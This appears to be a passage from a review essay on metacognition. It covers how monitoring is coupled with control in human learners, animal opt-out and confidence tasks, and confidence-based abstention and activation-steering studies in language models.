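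This is the best evidence that the meaning people give to effort matters, but it may not apply far beyond word lists. *Task-Dependent Effects of Effort Framing* (2026) repeated the manipulation with memorization and educational tasks, and found the effect only in memorization. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* (2023) suggests another possibility, that learners may experience the effort a task requires and the effort they choose to invest as separate from the start, rather than dividing up their effort afterwards. The two may be linked only because people often choose to invest what the task requires.

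In the sequential mode, monitoring and control take turns influencing each other. As Nelson and Narens described, a feeling of knowing prompts a search of memory. The result of the search, perhaps a first letter or nothing at all, then strengthens or weakens the feeling. Koriat and colleagues cite experiments that fit this pattern, in which the feeling of knowing depends early on the familiarity of the question and later on the fragments that people retrieve. Son and Metcalfe proposed a similar sequence for judgments of learning in 2005.

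### Asking for a judgment changes memory

Making a judgment of learning (JOL) can change the learning being judged. Soderstrom and colleagues suspected this when they tested the common assumption that asking for JOLs does not affect learning, in *Judgments of learning as memory modifiers* (2015). Ingendahl, Halamish and Undorf have since pooled 175 experiments with 15,079 adults in *Do immediate judgments of learning alter memory performance?* (2025). On average, people who made JOLs remembered slightly more, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (g = 0.22). The benefit was larger for related word pairs (g = 0.44), but there was a small loss for unrelated pairs (g = −0.09).

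The loss may be larger than that, because the meta-analysis found signs that journals favour results in which JOLs help. Undorf, Schäfer and Halamish (2024) also report 17 experiments in *Making Judgments of Learning Either Enhances or Impairs Memory*, and found the harm to unrelated pairs about as large and as robust as the benefit to related ones. In the explanation they favour, judging a pair such as *guitar – music* draws attention to the connection between the words, which later helps recall. With *bone – music* there is no ready connection, and judging takes up attention that the learner needs to invent one.

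A rival explanation, which gives control a larger role, is that making JOLs may persuade learners that they cannot master everything, so they give up on the hard pairs and concentrate on the easy ones. Ingendahl and Undorf (2026), in *Are restudy decisions reactively altered by judgments of learning?*, tested this with groups of 140 and 202 students. JOLs impaired recall of unrelated pairs, but students who made JOLs were not reliably less willing to restudy those pairs.

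That result seems to conflict with *Making Judgments of Learning Increases Restudy Choices*, in which making JOLs raised the share of items chosen for restudy by about 5 percentage points across three kinds of material. Two differences between the experiments might explain the conflict. Ingendahl and Undorf told students beforehand that they would not get to restudy anything, while students in the other experiments learned this only after choosing. Those students also made choices both with and without JOLs, and comparing each student's choices across the two conditions makes a small effect easier to detect.

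Whatever the explanation, in these effects the act of making a judgment changes memory, whatever the judgment's value. They therefore do not meet the coupling requirement, under which a JOL of 30% should lead to something different from a JOL of 80%. Even predicting what other people will remember improves one's own recall, according to *Making Judgments of Learning (JOLs) for Others Produces Positive Reactivity* (2026).

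### A requirement for a loop

Suppose we insisted that a self-evaluation counts as metacognition only if it comes first and then sets the effort. If Koriat and colleagues are right, the students in Experiment 1 would fail on most of their word pairs, although they were doing nothing more exotic than learning vocabulary. A one-way rule from monitoring to control misdescribes ordinary human metacognition. It is better to require a loop, in which what a system learns by monitoring can change some later act of control, even if the information came from an earlier one:

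$$\text{effort}_1 \rightarrow \text{judgment}_1 \rightarrow \text{effort}_2 \rightarrow \text{judgment}_2$$

A judgment based only on past effort can meet the requirement if the student uses it to choose which cards to study again. Suppose she computes each judgment mechanically, starting at 87% and subtracting four points for every second she spent on the card. This rule reproduces both averages in Experiment 1, 68% and 44%, and would predict recall better than chance. But if she writes the number down and never uses it, only the first arrow exists, and she fails the requirement however well the numbers predict her score. The same test applies to a language model that reports lower confidence after longer reasoning.

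People generally use their JOLs in this way when they can. In *Making Judgments of Learning Increases Restudy Choices*, JOLs and restudy choices correlated between −0.56 and −0.83. Metcalfe and Finn's illusions are better evidence that the judgments, or the feelings behind them, affect the choices. The students in Experiment 1 had no further decision to make about a pair after judging it, but only because the experiment was designed that way. Their JOLs can still meet the requirement, because it concerns what monitoring can change.

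If JOLs do not determine how long people study, the effort-first account must also explain how they decide when to stop. Koriat and colleagues suggest that learners may track their own effort and stop when it no longer increases. Monitoring would then control study from moment to moment through a signal other than the JOL, and the monitoring–control loop would already be running before anyone asks for a JOL. They offer this only as an exploratory idea, and Experiment 1 cannot test it.

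Coupling between monitoring and control does not guarantee good decisions. Kirk-Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Perceiving effort as poor learning*, had people try pairs of study strategies, such as rereading and self-testing, and then choose one for future use. The more effortful a strategy felt, the less effective people thought it was and the less likely they were to choose it. In the study that measured long-term retention, those who chose the more effortful strategy remembered more. The others' sense of effort shaped their judgments, which in turn guided their choices, and they probably learned less as a result.

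## Opting out and seeking hints in animals and infants

Monkeys and 20-month-old children cannot report how likely they are to remember something, as the students in the study experiments could. Experimenters instead have to find something these subjects do differently when their memory is poor. *Metacognition in Animals* (2009) describes a common approach, in which experimenters offer an animal both a test and a worthwhile alternative and see whether it declines the test when it does not know the answer.

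Opt-out and hint-seeking tests can detect monitoring only where it affects control, so a species that fails them may still have monitoring. Success can't show whether monitoring ever occurs without control, but it can show that the two are linked in a creature with no language.

### The opt-out task

Suppose a monkey gets a food it values at 10 for a correct answer, nothing for a wrong one, and a food it values at 6 for declining the test. If *p* is its chance of being right, it does best to take the test when

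$$10p > 6, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.6$$

With these payoffs, it should decline when its memory is poor and take the test when its memory is good.

A monkey that declines some tests might be doing so at random, so on some trials the experimenter removes the option to decline. Suppose each test has four pictures to choose from. The monkey remembers half the items well enough to score 90% on them, but it has forgotten the rest and guesses, scoring 25%. When it has to take every test, it scores 57.5% overall. If it can decline and turns down the tests on forgotten items, it scores 90% on the tests it accepts, whereas declining at random would leave its score at 57.5%. Higher accuracy on the tests it chooses to take than on those it is forced to take is therefore a sign that the monkey declines tests on items it has forgotten.

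Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, generalises this into four criteria. The animal must show a primary behaviour that an observer can score, and its performance must vary. It must also show a second behaviour that indicates monitoring or regulation, such as declining a test, and the experimenter must check that this behaviour correlates with the first. Several species meet all four criteria, but Hampton stresses that this does not establish the mechanism.

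### Monkeys that decline, bet and look

In Hampton's 2001 experiment, rhesus monkeys saw a picture and had to pick it out from others after a delay. Hampton lengthened the delay until their accuracy was above chance but not perfect. At the end of the delay, before the test pictures appeared, a monkey could accept the test and earn a favourite food if it was right, or decline and get a less desirable food for certain. On other trials, it had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate when they had chosen the test than when they had no choice.

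Hampton then changed the monkeys' memory directly. When no picture appeared at the start of a trial, leaving nothing to remember, they overwhelmingly declined the test. They also declined more often after longer delays. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of information seeking in an arctic fox, Hampton's monkeys stayed accurate even after long delays when they were free to decline.

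Kornell, Son and Terrace (2007), in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, put the decision after the answer instead. Their rhesus monkeys saw six pictures in turn and then had to find one of them among nine. Before learning whether it was right, a monkey placed a bet. A high-risk bet won three tokens, exchangeable for food, if the answer was correct and lost three if it was wrong, while a low-risk bet always won one. The high-risk bet pays better on average when

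$$3p - 3(1-p) > 1, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The monkeys bet high more often after correct answers than after errors. They had learned to bet on perceptual tasks and carried the skill over to this memory task.

In a second experiment, the monkeys learned to request hints on problems they would otherwise have to solve by trial and error. A hint, unlike a declined test, gives the monkey information it can use on the same problem. But hint-seeking is weaker evidence of monitoring, because a monkey could ask for one whenever a problem looks unfamiliar.

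Experiments with food hidden in tubes need much less training. An ape or monkey may or may not see which tube the experimenter puts the food in, and it can bend down to look through the tubes before choosing. Hampton reports that children, chimpanzees, orangutans and rhesus monkeys looked mainly when they had not seen the food go in. *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys* tested 120 monkeys on a single decision each and found that those with a blocked view tended to peer into a central spot from which they could check both hiding places.

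Such looking can be crude. Jordan, Allritz and colleagues (2025) found that capuchins searched to fill gaps in their knowledge, but found no evidence that the monkeys adapted the search to the kind of information they needed (*Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys*).

### Infants who ask a parent

*Infants ask for help when they know they don't know* (Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider, 2016) adapted the opt-out task for 80 children aged about 20 months. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes, put the boxes behind a curtain for 3, 6, 9 or 12 seconds, and then let the child point to one. On "impossible" trials, the experimenter hid the toy behind the curtain, so the child could not know where it was.

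Over two training trials, half the infants learned that they could look at their parent, who would then push the correct box forward. The other half had no such help. The test phase had up to ten trials.

| Infants | Pointing accuracy |
|---|---|
| Help available | 66% |
| No help available | 56% |
| Help available, trials where they saw the hiding | 69% |
| No help available, trials where they saw the hiding | 57% |

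Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The 21 infants whose requests covered the conditions being compared asked more often on impossible trials, and on the other trials they asked more often as the delay increased. The gain in accuracy on trials where the infants saw the object being hidden matters most, because training had taught them to ask only when they had not seen it.

Infants who could ask for help made fewer errors than the control group but gave just as many correct answers. Goupil and colleagues infer that they asked selectively to avoid mistakes. But selective asking doesn't fully explain this pattern. With two boxes, an infant who has forgotten still points to the right one half the time, so asking for help should have removed about as many lucky guesses as errors. Chance, or greater motivation in the help group, may have made up for the missing correct answers.

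Fourteen of the 40 infants who could ask for help never did, and they were right 56% of the time, like the control group. They may have felt sure of themselves, misunderstood the option, or felt unsure and not acted on it, and the task can't show which.

### The associative objection

Animals learn which situations bring little reward, and this learning alone can look like monitoring. The first opt-out study, by Smith and colleagues in 1995, trained a dolphin to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one. The dolphin used it mostly for tones close to 2,100 Hz, which were the hardest to classify. As Hampton points out, difficulty depended on pitch, so the dolphin could have learned to avoid certain pitches.

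To see how little this requires, imagine an animal that keeps a running value *V* for taking the test with each tone and updates it after every reward *r*:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

The learning rate, α, sets how far a single outcome shifts the value. Over many trials, *V* settles around the average reward. With the earlier payoffs of 10 and 6 and three equally common tones, the animal ends up as follows:

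| Tone | Chance of a correct answer | Value of taking the test | Value of declining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 9.5 | 6 | Take the test |
| Medium | 80% | 8 | 6 | Take the test |
| Hard | 50% | 5 | 6 | Decline |

This animal declines the hard trials and scores 87.5% on the tests it chooses, compared with 75% when it must take them all, so it shows the advantage of free over forced trials. But it has learned only how much reward to expect after each tone, and nothing about its own state on a particular trial.

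Couchman and colleagues (2010) tried to rule out this explanation by giving monkeys only deferred feedback on the hardest trials, so that they did not learn the result of each response as they made it. The monkeys still avoided those trials, and the researchers concluded that they were monitoring their decisions. But Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, showed that a simple reinforcement-learning model reproduces the key findings, along with several others that researchers had cited against associative accounts. Deferring feedback makes it harder to connect a stimulus with its outcome, but not necessarily impossible, because a run of hard trials still brings less reward on average.

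The simulations show that researchers cannot infer monitoring from these patterns of choice. They do not show that the monkeys learned in the same way as the model. Nor does learning by reward exclude monitoring, because an animal might learn from reward that a weak memory is a reason to decline. Hampton accepts that an animal's own cognitive states may enter into associations under the same rules as lights and tones. The dispute is therefore about which cue the animal has learned to use. (Whether judging a task's difficulty could ever count as judging one's own uncertainty is a separate question, taken up later.)

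### Which results survive

Hampton's 2009 review sorts the rival explanations by the cue involved. An animal might respond to something in its surroundings, such as pitch, or to its own behaviour, such as hesitation. The options might also compete, so that the animal declines by default when no answer comes to mind. Experimenters can rule out cues from the surroundings by using new stimuli, and competition between options by offering the chance to decline before or after the test rather than during it.

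| Experiment | Cues in the surroundings | Animal's own behaviour | Competing responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin and tones | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Food in tubes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Monkeys' bets | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| Monkeys' memory (2001) | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |

Hampton finds that introspection could explain every case but is needed to explain few, and calls it the most likely explanation only for the 2001 experiment. That experiment was Hampton's own, but its design supports the judgement. The monkeys saw new pictures every day and chose whether to take the test before it appeared. They might have declined when they noticed they were inattentive, perhaps from their posture. But they also declined most tests when no picture had been shown, so this explanation would require the missing picture to make them inattentive too.

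In the 2001 study, a monkey could see that no picture had appeared, and may have been able to tell a long delay from a short one, so declining the test in those cases did not require a check on memory. The advantage of free over forced trials in the first phase is stronger evidence, because the monkeys had not yet encountered the changes in delay or the missing pictures.

The monkeys' bets are also fairly good evidence for coupling, better than the table suggests, though they are poor evidence for introspection. The monkeys tended to make errors and bet small when they answered slowly, so they may have based their bets on their own slowness. Hampton treats slowness as public information because an observer with a stopwatch could use it too. But Koriat's students also seem to have judged their learning by the effort it took, and nobody concludes that they lacked metacognition. A monkey that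 bets according to its own hesitation is using one act of its own processing to guide its next decision.

The infants had much less opportunity than the monkeys to learn from reward. They had at most two trials at each level of difficulty, and Goupil and colleagues found no increase in requests for help as the session went on. They also tested whether infants turn to a parent by default when no answer comes to mind. Fifteen infants in the control group looked at their parent at times, but no more often after long delays or on impossible trials. This makes a default response less likely, though the comparison has little statistical power because there were only a few looks per group.

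Pigeons learn readily from reward, so they should succeed too if payoffs alone produced these results, but Hampton reports that they had not done so reliably. A decade later, Hampton (2019) wrote that "Monkeys are sometimes metacognitive" and that some of this metacognition appears to depend on introspection. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* also finds strong evidence that rhesus monkeys can accurately monitor some of their memories.

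A monkey can do all of this without thinking about its memory. Proust (2019) describes such animals as having procedural metacognition, meaning that they monitor their progress towards informational goals without representing their mental states as mental states. A weak memory can lead an animal to decline a test, much as a judgment of learning leads to restudy, even if the animal has no concept of remembering.

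### How long a rat will wait

An opt-out trial yields either an answer or a refusal, so the experimenter never sees both the animal's choice and its confidence in that choice. Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, add that an animal may opt out when its attention or motivation is low. Their rats instead made a choice on every trial, and the time they were willing to wait for a possible reward indicated their confidence.

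Each rat smelled a mixture of two odours and went to a left or right port depending on which odour was stronger. Water arrived 0.5 to 8 seconds after a correct choice. If the rat chose wrongly, no water came and it eventually gave up waiting. The researchers also withheld the water on 10–15% of correct trials to see how long a rat would wait when it was right.

The best waiting time depends on the rat's confidence. The longer it waits without water, the more likely it is that it chose the wrong port, and it should leave once the expected rate of reward there falls below what it could earn by starting again. If *C* is its confidence, κ the rate of reward available elsewhere and τ the time constant of the reward delays (1.5 seconds), then

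$$t_{\text{wait}} = \tau \ln\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\cdot\frac{1-\kappa\tau}{\kappa\tau}\right)$$

Suppose the rat could earn a reward every 7.5 seconds elsewhere. It should wait about 6.5 seconds if it is 95% confident, 2.7 seconds if it is 60% confident, and not at all if it is 20% confident or less.

All ten rats behaved roughly as the model predicts. For mixtures of intermediate difficulty, they were more often right on the trials where they waited longer. As the odours became easier to tell apart, the rats waited longer after correct choices and gave up sooner after errors. A rat that had learned only how often each mixture led to a reward would have waited equally long after right and wrong choices on the same mixture. These results are therefore better evidence of monitoring than refusals of hard trials are.

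In 2008, Kepecs and colleagues reported that many individual neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain involved in predicting rewards, fired at rates matching a model of confidence. Such recordings do not show whether the signal affects behaviour.

Lak and colleagues therefore silenced the region with the drug muscimol in four rats and compared those sessions with sessions in which the rats received saline or no injection. Neither accuracy nor the average wait across the rats changed. But waiting times became a worse guide to whether a rat had chosen correctly, because the rats waited less after correct choices and longer after errors. A general loss of patience would have shortened both waits. The drug had no such effect in three other rats in which the researchers had missed the region.

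This is the animal experiment most similar to Kumaran and colleagues' intervention on a language model. It shows that an animal can choose as accurately as before while the quality of those choices becomes less closely linked to what it does next. The sample was only four rats, and the drug weakened the link without abolishing it.

The experiment doesn't show whether the drug impaired monitoring or its connection to control. If the orbitofrontal cortex computes confidence, the drug impaired monitoring. Lak and colleagues think it more likely that other regions compute confidence along with the choice and pass it on, so monitoring may have survived but stopped influencing waiting. Recording from those regions while the orbitofrontal cortex is silent could help distinguish these possibilities. If the confidence signal were still there, the rat would have accurate monitoring but a damaged connection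 to control, which its behaviour alone could not reveal.

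## Abstaining when confidence is low

People, unlike the animals in opt-out tests, can rate their confidence in an answer and then decide whether to give it, so researchers can measure how closely the decision follows the rating. Researchers can make the same comparison in language models, and can also try to change a model's confidence by intervening on its internal activity.

### Monitoring, criterion and reporting in people

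*Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) gives the example of a witness who names three of the five people present at an event. She has recalled 60% of the names with 100% accuracy. If she adds a fourth person who was not there, she has still recalled 60% of the names, but her accuracy drops to 75%. She can protect her accuracy by saying "I don't remember", but she may then withhold a correct name.

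In their model, a person retrieves her best candidate answer and assesses the probability that it is correct. She gives the answer if that probability reaches a criterion, which depends on the penalty for errors and the reward for correct answers. Her performance depends on how well her assessments separate right answers from wrong ones, how closely her decisions to answer follow those assessments, and where she sets the criterion.

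Koriat and Goldsmith measured all of this in 71 students, who took the same 60-question general-knowledge test twice. The first time, they had to answer every question and rate their confidence. The second time, they could skip questions. A correct answer earned one shekel, while an error cost one shekel in one group and ten in the other.

| Students who | Accuracy when forced to answer | Accuracy with skipping, penalty 1 | Accuracy with skipping, penalty 10 |
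|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote their own answers | 46.7% | 76.4% | 88.1% |
| Chose from five options | 63.5% | 84.4% | 91.1% |

In becoming more accurate, the students also withheld some correct answers. After adjustment for differences in what the groups knew, the heavier penalty raised accuracy by about 7 points but reduced the number of correct answers by between 5 and 6 per 100 questions.

Students' confidence correlated more strongly with their decision to answer than with whether the answer was correct. Among students who wrote their own answers, the gamma correlations were 0.97 with the decision to answer and 0.87 with correctness. Among those who chose from options, they were 0.93 and 0.68. A model that used one confidence criterion for each student reproduced 92% of their decisions about whether to answer.

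In a second experiment, 30 students were also asked deceptive questions, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. The correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.26 on these questions, compared with 0.90 on ordinary ones. Yet the correlation between confidence and the decision to answer was still 0.88, so the students followed their confidence almost as closely as on ordinary questions, presumably because they had no better guide.

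### When an answer is worth the risk

The best criterion follows from the payoffs. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one scores −*k* and abstaining scores 0. If the probability of being right is *c*, answering earns on average

$$c - k(1-c)$$

This is more than abstaining earns when *c*(1 + *k*) > *k*, so the rule is to answer only if

$$c > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If an error loses 3 points, the threshold for answering is 75%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. Someone facing four questions with chances of 95%, 80%, 70% and 40% would expect to score −0.6 by answering them all and 1.0 by answering only the first two.

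With penalties of 1 and 10 shekels, the best thresholds are 50% and 91%. Koriat and Goldsmith estimated that the students' actual thresholds were 61% and 84% on average, so the students adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. *No Special K!* (2007) used questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, and in one condition deducted a quarter of a point for each error. The threshold is then 20%, the chance of guessing correctly among five options, so a test-taker who can rule out even one option should guess.

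The rule assumes calibrated confidence. At *k* = 3, answers given with 80% confidence but right only 60% of the time lose 0.6 points each on average.

### Coverage and accuracy

Machine-learning researchers call this selective prediction. Coverage is the share of questions a system answers, and accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. Raising the confidence threshold for answering usually raises accuracy and lowers coverage.

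Suppose a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated and every level from 0 to 100% is equally common. If the model answers only when its confidence is at least *t*, its coverage (the fraction of questions it answers) is 1 − *t*, and its accuracy on those questions is (1 + *t*)/2.

| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy | Correct answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 50 |
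| 50% | 50% | 75% | 37.5 |
| 75% | 25% | 87.5% | 21.9 |
| 90% | 10% | 95% | 9.5 |

Raising accuracy by 25 percentage points through abstaining means withholding 12.5 correct answers, and raising it by another 12.5 points means withholding 15.6 more. Koriat and Goldsmith simulated nearly the same case and also found that each further point of accuracy loses more correct answers. A model that could perfectly distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones would lose none.

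In many AI systems, code outside the model compares the model's confidence with a threshold. It may score an answer by its output probability, or by how often the model's answers agree when it is asked the same question several times, and then hide answers that score too low. Other methods fine-tune the model with supervision, for instance to produce special tokens that express its confidence. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a wider shift from using uncertainty as a passive measure of a model's reliability to using it to guide what the system does in real time.

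Kumaran and colleagues asked instead whether language models use their confidence to abstain without such additions. Their experiment had four phases.

### GPT-4o's unstated threshold

Phase 1 provided the confidence measures, and GPT-4o answered 63.7% of its 1,000 questions correctly. Phase 2 repeated the questions and added abstaining as a fifth option. The prompt said that it was better to be safe than sorry and that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them did.

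GPT-4o now abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its Phase 1 confidence predicted which ones. To test other explanations, Kumaran and colleagues also measured how hard each question was over 20 runs with the options shuffled, how easily Wikipedia searches turned up relevant text, and features of the question's wording and topic. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these. Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen models also abstained more when their confidence was low. A Llama model abstained on only 4% of questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

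GPT-4o was equally likely to answer and to abstain when its confidence was near 77%. By the reject rule, this threshold would suit someone for whom a wrong answer is 3.3 times as bad as a correct answer is good. DeepSeek's threshold of 74% implies a ratio of 2.9, and Gemma's threshold of 38% implies a ratio of only 0.6. These figures are estimates from fitted curves. GPT-4o's threshold comes from a fit that also included question difficulty, and the coefficients that Kumaran and colleagues report for confidence alone give a threshold nearer 56%.

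GPT-4o also applied its threshold loosely, as its chance of abstaining fell by only about 12 percentage points for every 10 points of added confidence. It was right on 69.1% of the questions it answered, only about 5 points more than without abstaining, and it answered only 30% of all the questions correctly. The Haifa students who chose from five options started at almost the same accuracy, reached 84.4% under the lighter penalty and still got 47% of all the questions right. The comparison is rough because the students had different questions and real money at stake. If each error had lost 3 points, GPT-4o would have averaged −0.10 points per question, which is better than its −0.45 without abstaining but worse than the 0 it would have scored by never answering.

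### Thresholds in the instructions

In Phase 4, the researchers prompted the model to judge its confidence silently and to answer only if that confidence was above a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. Varying the threshold changes the criterion for answering but not the question, much as the penalties did in the Haifa experiment.

GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its Phase 1 confidence affected its decisions about as much as the instruction did. It did not follow the rule literally. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered under any threshold below 80%, but it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was about 46%. DeepSeek came closest to following the instruction, and was equally likely to abstain or answer at a threshold of about 76%.

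With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no reliable effect. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Under that prompt, Gemma's confidence helped predict which questions it declined. Choosing the prompt for its overall abstention rate did not guarantee this result. But seven of the paraphrases did not raise abstention above 80% even at a threshold that no answer could exceed. Gemma's ability to regulate its answers by a stated threshold therefore depends heavily on the wording of the prompt.

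### Changing confidence inside the model

Phases 2 and 4 show that confidence predicts abstention. To test whether it causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering on Gemma 3 27B in Phase 3. A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the token as a long list of numbers called activations. To steer a model towards high confidence, researchers subtract the average activations in low-confidence trials from the average in high-confidence trials. They add the difference, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model processes a new question. Subtracting the vector instead steers the model towards low confidence.

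Kumaran and colleagues built the vector from 25 trials of each kind and tested it on 500 other questions, using the Phase 2 wording. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of them. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised that to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the low-confidence steering and 53.7% with the high-confidence steering.

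They also used mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect occurs through each possible pathway. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in how confidence related to abstaining. They interpreted this to mean that steering mostly changed the monitoring and left the decision rule largely unchanged.

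It is less clear that what they changed was confidence in the answer. They sorted trials by a margin, the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining:

$$m = \max(C_1, C_2, C_3, C_4) - C_{\text{abstain}}$$

Both groups included only trials that Gemma had answered correctly, so they did not differ in what it chose, but it came closer to abstaining in the low group. The best answer had an average probability of 64% in the high group and 29% in the low group, while abstaining had 12% and 27%. The vector may therefore contain a push towards or away from the abstention option, along with any confidence in the answer. That push could change how often Gemma abstains without changing its confidence.

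The mediation analysis does not remove this doubt. Gemma gave whichever option had the highest probability, so it abstained whenever the abstention option was more probable than its top answer. The "confidence" route in the analysis is the change in the gap between these two probabilities. Finding that most of the effect passed through that gap is therefore close to finding that steering changed the choice.

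In Phase 1, however, when Gemma had no option to abstain, its activations at the position where the researchers steered predicted its later confidence scores, accounting for 58% of the variation in the probability-based measure. Gemma therefore had information about its confidence at that position, but this does not establish that the vector worked by changing its confidence.

### Uncertainty measured without the option to abstain

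A better test would derive the steering vector only from activations recorded while the model answers questions, then check whether steering with it changes how often the model abstains. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, comes close. It identifies directions in the model's activations that track uncertainty among the answer options while the model answers factual questions. These directions carried over to other datasets, to the model's stated confidence and to its decisions to delegate a question, and steering along them changed how often it delegated.

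This supports a causal path from uncertainty about an answer to a decision not to give it. Removing the directions had weaker and more selective effects than adding to them. The signal is therefore enough to influence delegation, but the model seems to have other ways of reaching the decision. Silencing the rats' orbitofrontal cortex also had only a partial effect on their waiting.

A companion study, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, tests where such a path might come from, using the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Its hypothesis is that a model already has a weak evaluation of its own uncertainty, and that later training connects this evaluation to confidence reports and delegation.

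### Confidence or commitment?

Despite its weaker discrimination, verbal confidence helped to predict abstention in all four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed. Its correlation with the probability-based measure was only about 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers therefore suggest that abstention draws on a second evaluation as well as on the strength of the evidence for each option.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) proposes that a model's verbal confidence reflects how committed it is to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. Models first answered a question and rated their confidence, with no mention of abstaining. They then saw their answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". Verbal confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC across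 eight models. For probability-based confidence, the average difference was close to zero.

Verbal confidence could predict abstention better than correctness simply because a model abstains whenever its confidence is low. Its confidence would then predict its abstentions perfectly, however badly it predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that the probabilities could account for. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance. Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence partly reflects readiness to commit to an answer, separately from any estimate of whether it is true.

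That conclusion depends on where the errors in verbal confidence come from. If they arise only when the model reports its confidence, they should not predict abstention, and Kumaran's argument works. But if a noisy estimate of correctness guides both the report and the decision, the noise will affect both. The remaining confidence will then predict abstention without predicting correctness, just as the gambler's baseless hunches predict her bets. Noise less naturally explains the cases in which lower remaining confidence went with *more* correct answers, though these strong departures were a minority and the median was near chance.

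The Haifa students' confidence was also a better predictor of whether they answered than of whether they were correct. On deceptive questions, confidence had a correlation of 0.88 with answering and 0.26 with accuracy. Koriat and Goldsmith still treated confidence as an estimate of correctness, but took this result as a sign that the students trusted it too much.

A system can meet the coupling requirement even if its confidence estimates are poor. A signal that reflects only readiness to commit to an answer would be a bigger problem, because control might then have no evaluation to use. Evidence from Gemma 4 31B's activations suggests this is a real possibility. Just after the model answered, and before it saw the option to abstain, its activations predicted whether it would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Activations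 along the decision direction also fell into two distinct groups, one about as large as the share of answers the model later withheld. This looks more like a decision already forming than a graded estimate of correctness.

Kumaran then built a steering vector from first-phase activations by taking the difference between high and low verbal confidence and removing what it shared with the probabilities. Steering towards low confidence increased abstention in the second phase. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 seldom abstained anyway. The model could not abstain in the first phase, so this result largely answers the objection that the earlier vector encoded the choice of the abstention option. But the new vector could still encode readiness to commit to an answer.

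Kumaran does not claim that the verbal report causes abstention. The proposed cause is an internal state that produces both the report and the decision:

$$\text{report} \leftarrow \text{internal state} \rightarrow \text{abstention}$$

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) swapped activations between high- and low-confidence trials at the same point, just after the answer. Kumaran cites it as evidence that the model's state at that point helps produce its confidence report. When a model reasoned at length before answering, disrupting that point had no visible effect, possibly because the information was spread over the whole chain of reasoning.

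### The claim that there is no signal

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that language models "lack metacognition entirely". On their account, a model only continues text with likely words, so when it writes "I'm not sure", it is repeating a familiar phrase that doesn't reflect any internal confidence. They also argue that a model cannot suspend judgement as people can, because it must always produce an output.

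The last point is true but proves little, because the output can be a refusal. The claim that models have no internal confidence signal is hard to reconcile with the experiments. Researchers can decode such a signal before a model answers, and it predicts abstention better than features of the question do. In Llama-3.3-70B, steering along directions linked to answer uncertainty also changes delegation. None of this requires a model to have beliefs or to understand that it might be wrong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could still argue that this signal falls short of human metacognition, but they would have to give up the claim that it does not exist.

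They have better evidence about what models write. Liu and colleagues cite work in which frontier models largely failed to express their uncertainty faithfully, even with special prompts. But telling a model in its instructions that it has good metacognition made its expressions of uncertainty more faithful, as did rewarding metacognitive accuracy in training.

### Reasoning models and newer systems

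GPT-4o and Gemma 3 are old by late 2026, and Kumaran and colleagues had them answer without reasoning first. Kumaran's later study tested four reasoning models, including Google's Gemini Flash 3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, verbal confidence again predicted whether a model would commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. These results are correlational.

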